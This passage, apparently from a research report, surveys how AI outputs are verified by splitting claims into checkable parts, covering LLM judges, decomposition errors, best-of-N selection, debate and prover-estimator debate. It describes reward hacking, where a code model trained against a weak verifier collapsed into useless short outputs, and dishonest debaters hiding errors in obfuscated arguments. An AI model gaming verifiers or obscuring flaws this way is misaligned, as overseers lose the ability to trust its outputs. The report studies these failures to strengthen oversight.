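In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) kept the judge and the candidate answers fixed and changed the rule for choosing among them. A small model wrote four answers to each of 30 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Choosing the most common answer gave 6 correct answers, while letting the judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, choose gave only 3.

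Under a stricter rule, the system kept the most common answer if it appeared in the supplied documents. Otherwise, it used the judge's choice, but only if that appeared there word for word. If neither appeared but an answer from a separate attempt at the question did, the system used that one. The system got 8 questions right under this rule, 6.7 points better than a majority vote, although the same judge had been 10 points worse than a majority vote under the other rule.

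These differences amount to three questions and two questions, and the gain over majority voting could easily be due to chance. In a larger run with 300 questions, the harm did not recur, and the judge alone did about as well as the majority vote (15.7% and 15.3%). The stricter rule again gave a modest benefit, reaching 17.3%.

The new system also differed from the judge-only one in more than its rule. It made a separate attempt at the problem, which produced half of the eight answers that replaced the majority's in the small run. On 500 grade-school maths problems, the stricter rule ignored the judge's preference and used the separately derived answer if it passed a consistency check, and the majority's answer otherwise. It scored 58.2%, against 55.8% for majority voting. This is evidence that a second attempt at the problem helps, but not that the rule makes better use of the judge's scores.

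The argument for restricting the judge doesn't depend on these small samples. Under the stricter rule for documents, the judge can't overturn a correct majority answer that appears in them, however confident it is in a different one. However, the word-for-word test also rejects correct paraphrases.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad also gave each reasoning step seven scores, including logical validity and support from documents, and combined them into one training reward. Training with this reward worked no better than ordinary training, which they blame on merging the scores into a single number. But their formula capped the reward of any step that failed on logic or support, so plain averaging does not explain the result. They also ran each training method only once, so they could have missed a small effect.

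### When splitting beats one whole check

The 20-part example assumes that only one check can catch the mistake. Splitting helps more when every check has a chance of catching it, as each random test of a matrix product does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this case for a person who questions a model about its claim.

Their guarantees use three numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The others are c, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly, and a, the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what the check needs. After n checks that must all pass:

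chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c × (1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The errors don't have to be independent, as long as each limit holds whatever happened in the earlier checks. Both expressions shrink as n grows, so the target for false claims sets a minimum number of checks and the target for true claims sets a maximum. In one example, any number from 2 to 11 meets both targets, but in others no number does.

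Splitting has a provable advantage when the small checks meet the targets for both accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, while a single check of the whole claim with the same total effort misses at least one target. Suppose a person must accept at most 5% of false matrix products and at least 90% of true ones. If they multiply the matrices directly and do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, they could accept up to 6.2% of false products, which is too many. With five random tests, each of which misses an error half the time, they accept at most 3.3% of false products and at least 91.1% of true ones.

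To meet both targets, the person must get each small test right at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the whole multiplication. The small tests must therefore be much easier, not just shorter. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assumed rather than measured how demanding each task was. Halving the assumed mental load of the whole multiplication lets it meet both targets too, with limits of 3.4% and 96.6%. The result also compares guarantees, not actual error rates.

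Random checking takes many checks when each one covers little of the claim. Suppose a person is confirming that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, checks one at random each time, and is right 90% of the time. They need more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% target. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and, if errors on repeat checks are independent, would let a schedule with one conflict through at most 1% of the time. With either method, the person would probably reject most good schedules if even a small share of their mistakes were false alarms.

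Questions without a known chance of exposing a mistake offer no such guarantee. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 freely about its answers. On GPQA, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without a change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. The higher rate for wrong answers may be due to chance, but there is no sign that Haiku favoured correct answers on this harder set.

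### Wrong acceptances against wrong rejections

A designer can usually make each check stricter or more lenient. Under the all-must-pass rule, this choice affects the two kinds of error unequally, because a correct claim has to pass every check, while only one check may be able to catch a single mistake. Suppose a more lenient verifier accepts 99.5% of true parts and 20% of false ones. For 20-part claims, it accepts 90% of correct ones instead of 67%, and 18% of those with one false part instead of 6.8%.

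Which is better depends on what happens next. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues point out that a wrongly accepted step can mislead everything built on it, while after a wrong rejection the generator can often just try again. They let a designer fix a budget of wrong acceptances and ask how many mistakes of both kinds a verifier may then make while it learns from corrections. If one of N candidate verifiers is perfect and the budget is k, the total need never exceed the largest m for which:

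C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ N

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For a million candidates, raising the error budget from zero to one cuts the limit from 999,999 to 1,413. Each further increase saves less, with a budget of two cutting the limit to 181 and a budget of three to 70.

These are worst cases for a verifier that is still learning and is told the right answer after every verdict, so they don't predict the error rates of a finished one. Balcan and colleagues also treat the case where each kind of mistake carries a known penalty and the verifier tries to keep the total low. That may suit most users better than a ban on wrong acceptances. If rejecting a proof means one more attempt and accepting a bad one wastes a week of an expert's time, strict checks are worth many wrong rejections. They may not be worth that many when there is a single repair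 and no second attempt.

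## Where splitting fails, and what a generator that seeks high scores does to it

A rule for combining verdicts can only use the parts it receives. If those parts don't together imply the original claim, the system can accept a false claim even when every checker is right. Optimising a generator for high scores makes this more likely, because optimisation selects for whatever the checkers accept.

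### Failures at each stage

The splitter may change the claim's meaning. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. GPT-4o split it into two parts, one of which was that Ronaldo has a team. The original claim presupposes this. If the evidence is a list of match results, a checker may find no support for that part and reject the claim, whatever the results were. Dropping a qualifier is more dangerous. If "most trials found a benefit" becomes "trials found a benefit", a checker may accept it even if only two of fifty trials found one.

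The parts may also leave out a case. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes a problem that asks which values of a make the maximum of a function between 0 and 2 equal to 3. The answer is 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. A program put 2 into the function, found a maximum of 3 and passed the answer. It never received the value 0, so it could not test it. If P(x) means that x is a solution and C is the set of proposed solutions, a full check has to establish two things:

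correctness: P(c) holds for every c in C

completeness: every x for which P(x) holds is in C

The program tested only correctness.

Another failure is a premise that one part uses and no part proves. Suppose a model argues that its bug fix is correct, partly because a binary search will find the right record in a sorted list. The checker receives "the list is sorted" as a premise and rightly accepts the step, but nothing in the argument shows that the list is sorted. Requiring every premise to come from the problem or an earlier part prevents this only if the system confirms that each premise appears there. A simple program can confirm this if the premises are numbered, but if they are written in prose, it takes another judgement, which may be wrong.

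A claim can be false even when all its parts are true. "The firm cut staff because its profits fell" splits naturally into "the firm cut staff" and "its profits fell". Both may be true even if the firm cut staff because it had bought new machines. Neither part says that the fall in profits caused the cuts. The system therefore needs a further sub-claim, that the parts together imply the original, and this is often the hardest one to judge.

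Finally, a part may still be too hard for its checker. A short claim, such as one about the remainder after a million squarings, can take a long calculation to check. A part can also contain too much. In an analysis of wrong verdicts, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system sometimes left a claim with several components unsplit, then accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

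### How much splitting errors matter

Obvious splitting errors seem fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports that a manual check of 120 passages and their splits found problems in 11. Five splits changed the meaning slightly, three were incomplete, two left a word such as "it" unexplained and one contained an uninformative part. None left anything out or invented anything. Correcting the 11 splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average.

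Splitting can still make verdicts much worse. Zheng and Lee tested MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against supplied documents, on whole claims and on split ones. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible verdicts, out of 100.

| Claims | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims (FEVEROUS) | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| Claims that link two facts (HOVER) | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Claims that link three facts (HOVER) | 71.7 | 61.7 |
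| Claims that link four facts (HOVER) | 67.0 | 53.1 |
| Claims about COVID-19 (Healthver) | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| Average | 73.3 | 65.7 |

The loss was largest for claims that link four facts, which splitting should help most. This is probably because the splitter treated the parts as independent. In a claim about where a film's director was born, the part about the birthplace makes no sense without the part that identifies the director. More parts also create more chances of a wrong rejection. Zheng and Lee were promoting a method without splitting, and they used instructions written for a different system, so a better splitter might reduce the loss. Their fine-tuned model averaged 82.1 on whole claims, but it had trained on examples from the same collections, so that score is weak evidence about splitting.

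*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that earlier results on splitting were mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker that Zheng and Lee used, reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It advises against splitting claims until doing so clearly improves accuracy.

How much splitting helps depends partly on the evidence each checker receives. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one collection when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting made almost no difference on that collection. On another, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by nearly 7 points. Irrelevant parts can also reduce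 accuracy. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the fact in dispute.

In other cases, splitting helps the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three components, one of which gave the wrong direction for the degeneration of certain nerve cells. A checker that reads such a claim whole may find strong support for the other components and accept it. The system reached the right verdict when it checked the decisive component alone. This works only if one refuted part is enough to refute the claim, since a majority vote among the three parts would accept the claim despite the error.

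### A checker that passed all its tests

Yin built a system that splits a maths problem, solves the pieces, checks them and combines the results. A language model split the problem, and the checker was based on SymPy, a program for exact algebra. The checker got all 42 test cases right. But on 20 maths problems, the full system answered 16, 15 and 13 correctly in three runs, while the same kind of model alone answered all 20 correctly every time.

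The errors came from the model, not the checker. Sometimes the model gave the checker the wrong sub-problem, which it then checked correctly. Sometimes the pieces were right, but the model changed the answer while combining them. In other cases the model wrote the wrong condition for the checker to test. Yin attributes most of the variation in accuracy to the splitting.

The experiment was small, using one model and 42 test cases that Yin wrote. The unaided model got every problem right, so checking could not have raised accuracy on them. The result still shows that a checker's accuracy on well-formed sub-problems is a poor guide to how well the whole system works. Yin also reports successes, including one where the system's final answer was the interval from −1 to 1 when the correct interval was from 0 to 1. A check of the final answer caught the error, which was not apparent from the individual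 steps.

### What a proof assistant leaves open

As the earlier heater example showed, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. One risk is that the statement is too weak. In Yin's example, Lean would accept a proof that the maximum is 3 if a = 2, because that is true. The problem was to find every value of a that makes the maximum 3, so the right statement is that the maximum is 3 exactly when a is 0 or 2. Lean would reject any proof that 2 is the only value.

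A formal statement can also be true for a reason its author did not intend. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a shop's stock never falls below zero, and represents stock as a natural number. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so the proof is trivial and doesn't show whether the shop can sell goods it doesn't have. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if a statement assumes that n is odd and divisible by 4, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

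If a language model writes the formal statements, it can reintroduce these mistakes in the step that was supposed to remove them. Yin points to Safe, a system that checks individual reasoning steps with Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but a language model writes the statements and so determines which cases they cover. Yin describes where errors can enter but doesn't measure how often they do. Authors can catch some of them by testing the formal definitions on examples with known answers, including examples that should fail.

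### Why selection finds the verifier's mistakes

The errors described so far happen by chance, but selecting answers for high scores makes them more common among the answers a system submits. In the earlier 20-part example, the verifier accepted a claim with one false part 6.8% of the time. If a generator produces 32 such claims and the verifier's decisions on them are independent, it accepts at least one about 90% of the time.

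Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse selection of the highest-scoring of N answers, known as best-of-N. They rescale both the true quality and the verifier's score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They assume that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average quality of the submitted answer is then:

ρ × (average of the highest of N scores) ≈ ρ × √(2 ln N)

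The approximation holds for very large N. In the proof, each answer's quality is ρ times its score plus an error unrelated to the score. Selection uses only the scores, so this error still averages zero among the selected answers.

With ρ = 0.5, the best score among 10 answers averages 1.54, but the quality of that answer averages 0.77. Among 1,000 answers, the averages are 3.24 and 1.62. The submitted answer gets better, but the amount by which the verifier overrates it grows just as fast. This happens even without any deception by the generator.

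A weak verifier therefore wastes computation. For very large N, it must choose among about N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect verifier choosing among N. With N = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this formula gives 10,000 answers, but the exact calculation gives about 570, so the formula is a poor guide at practical sizes. Reddy M and Karmakar found that it overstated the requirement by a factor of 8 to 24 in their tests.

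The simulation agreed with the exact formula to within about 0.01 standard deviations. This confirms the algebra but not the assumptions, because the simulation drew its numbers from the same normal distributions that the formula assumes. Tests on programs show that the assumptions can fail badly. In a small artificial programming language, a verifier scored programs by their surface features. The quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, although the formula never predicts a fall. Quality was down to 0.10 at 2,048 candidates, while selection by running the programs reached 0.83.

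In a richer language, a similar verifier's choices instead stopped improving as candidates were added. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with quality, but its choices achieved only 0.32 of what perfect selection would have. A stronger verifier's choices kept improving through 4,096 candidates. Correlation is measured across all the answers, but selection depends on the few with the highest scores, where features the verifier overrates can be concentrated.

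Reddy M and Karmakar also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write real programs, and had two models judge which were best without being able to run the code. They divided the quality of each judge's choices by the quality of the best available. With Haiku itself as judge, this ratio fell from 0.84 for two candidates to 0.73 for 32, on 60 problems where the candidates differed in quality. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance. More candidates also raise the best available quality, so the ratio can fall even if the chosen programs don't get worse.

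They contrast the 0.73 with the judge's correlation of only 0.12, and conclude that the formula can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. But the comparison is misleading, because a program picked blindly also passes some tests and so earns part of the 0.73, whereas a blind pick earns zero in the formula. A revised formula based on the ranking of the answers predicted the ratio with a median error of about 4% on 21 problems, but was less accurate in the artificial language.

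They also searched each set of 32 honestly written programs for the one that Haiku overrated most. On average, Haiku's score for that program exceeded its true quality by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding that program required knowing the programs' true quality, so this is a worst case, and selecting by score would usually produce a smaller gap.

### Training against a fixed verifier

Training for high scores leads the generator to produce more answers that exploit the verifier's mistakes, including text that misleads the verifier in ways unrelated to whether the claim is true.

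Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write programs, with rewards from a deliberately weak verifier. Over 400 steps, the verifier's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score, measured by running the tests, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the model came to produce useless outputs about 17 tokens long.

In another run, they refitted the verifier every 25 steps after executing a tenth of the recent programs. The true score ended at 0.40, or at 0.29 when a language model supplied the new labels instead of execution. These figures come from one run of each kind. Even the model trained on the real test results fell from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46, so the weak verifier probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. The difference between 0.06 and 0.40 is still large. However, the verifier's measured error on the executed programs did not reliably show when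 it was overrating the model most.

This pressure also affects how the generator splits a claim into parts. If the checkers handle long paragraphs badly, training will favour traces that put doubtful steps into long paragraphs. If nobody checks that the parts cover every case, training will favour traces that leave out awkward ones.

### Obfuscated arguments

Splitting can also turn an easy question into parts that nobody can refute. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

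One example is a false claim that a large number is prime. Let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest prover claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false. If the opponent challenges a range, the prover divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

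Both sides know that the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can say where. An honest opponent can only tell the judge that some part must be false. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument, so the judge learns nothing. Separate checkers have the same problem, because none can find a factor in its own range. If they accept whatever they can't refute, the system accepts a false claim, and if they reject whatever they can't confirm, it rejects true claims too.

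Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making the prover write out a full argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out the full argument is often impractical, because a calculation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write in steps a person can judge. Splitting a claim repeatedly and following only one branch would avoid writing everything out, but it brings the obfuscation problem back.

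### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false part.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into a few sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among them.
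3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the next question to split.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim directly.

Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new ones. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's.

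Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can treat each as equally likely to be the false one, which gives every sub-claim a 90% probability of being true and the argument as a whole a probability of zero. Nine times out of ten, the prover will pick a true sub-claim, for which the estimate was off by only 0.1. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the error.

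This creates a problem for honest provers, because an estimator can cast slight doubt on every part of a sound argument. The method therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable (this ρ has nothing to do with the correlation above) if the following holds for every ε:

if each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε

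Suppose a conclusion follows the majority of five sub-claims, all true. At least three answers must change to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 5/3. If the conclusion instead requires all five sub-claims to be true, changing one answer is enough, so ρ is 5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with d rounds of splitting. If the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is an estimator that limits the average reward to:

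(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that often lies therefore gets less reward than an honest one. This limit holds even for unstable arguments. But an honest prover whose only arguments are unstable may lose, so the method can reject true claims that it cannot tell from false ones.

Stability also determines how quickly training can detect lying. In ordinary recursive debate with five sub-claims per round and six rounds, an opponent that picks at random would follow the false branch about once in 5⁶, or 15,625, debates. For majority arguments of the kind above, prover-estimator debate would need on the order of (5/3)⁶, or about 21, debates. For arguments that need every sub-claim, ρ is 5 and prover-estimator debate needs about as many debates as ordinary recursive debate. Most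 of the claims this report is concerned with are of this kind, since a chain of dependent steps fails if any step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with q, the number of sub-claims per round. It contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 32,768 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. This shows that a small enough estimator exists, but not that training would find it. The guarantees apply to average rewards, so an individual debate can still reach the wrong result.

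The work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is purely theoretical, though they recommend experiments, including training the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The June 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

### Simpler safeguards

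If a separate model splits the claim, the generator can't choose parts that suit it, but the splitter can still make mistakes. In Zheng and Lee's comparison, the splitter, GPT-4o, did not write the claims and gained nothing from a high score, yet splitting lowered accuracy on every collection. An independent splitter also can't help much with an obfuscated argument if the prover supplied the only available reasons.

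Checking that the parts cover the whole works well when a program can list everything they should include. In Yin's problem about the maximum, SymPy could solve for all the values of a and compare them with the proposed ones, and this would expose the missing 0. Yin argues that nothing similar exists for medical diagnosis or fact-checking, because no program can list every relevant fact about the world. A model can still look for gaps in such an argument, but if it finds none, someone would have to verify that conclusion too.

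Spot checks by people can measure how often the system accepts wrong claims. If 2% of accepted claims are wrong, a person who recognises every error has to check 149 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But people also miss errors. When Yin tested a model on invented medical cases, a simple rule about missing test results flagged three overconfident diagnoses, one of which a human reviewer had marked as correct.

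It is less clear which claims people should check to improve the verifier. Reddy M and Karmakar found that in their artificial programming language, 300 labels on programs the verifier had chosen helped more than 3,000 on random ones. On real code, 720 labels on chosen programs helped slightly less than 720 on random ones. The labels came from running tests, so human labels, which are slower and less accurate, might give different results.

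A separate check of the whole claim can catch errors that checks of the parts miss. One such check caught the altered interval in Yin's system, and the Miller–Rabin test would refute the false claim that x is prime without needing to find a factor of x. Such checks are available only for some claims, but there is little reason to leave one out when it takes little compute.
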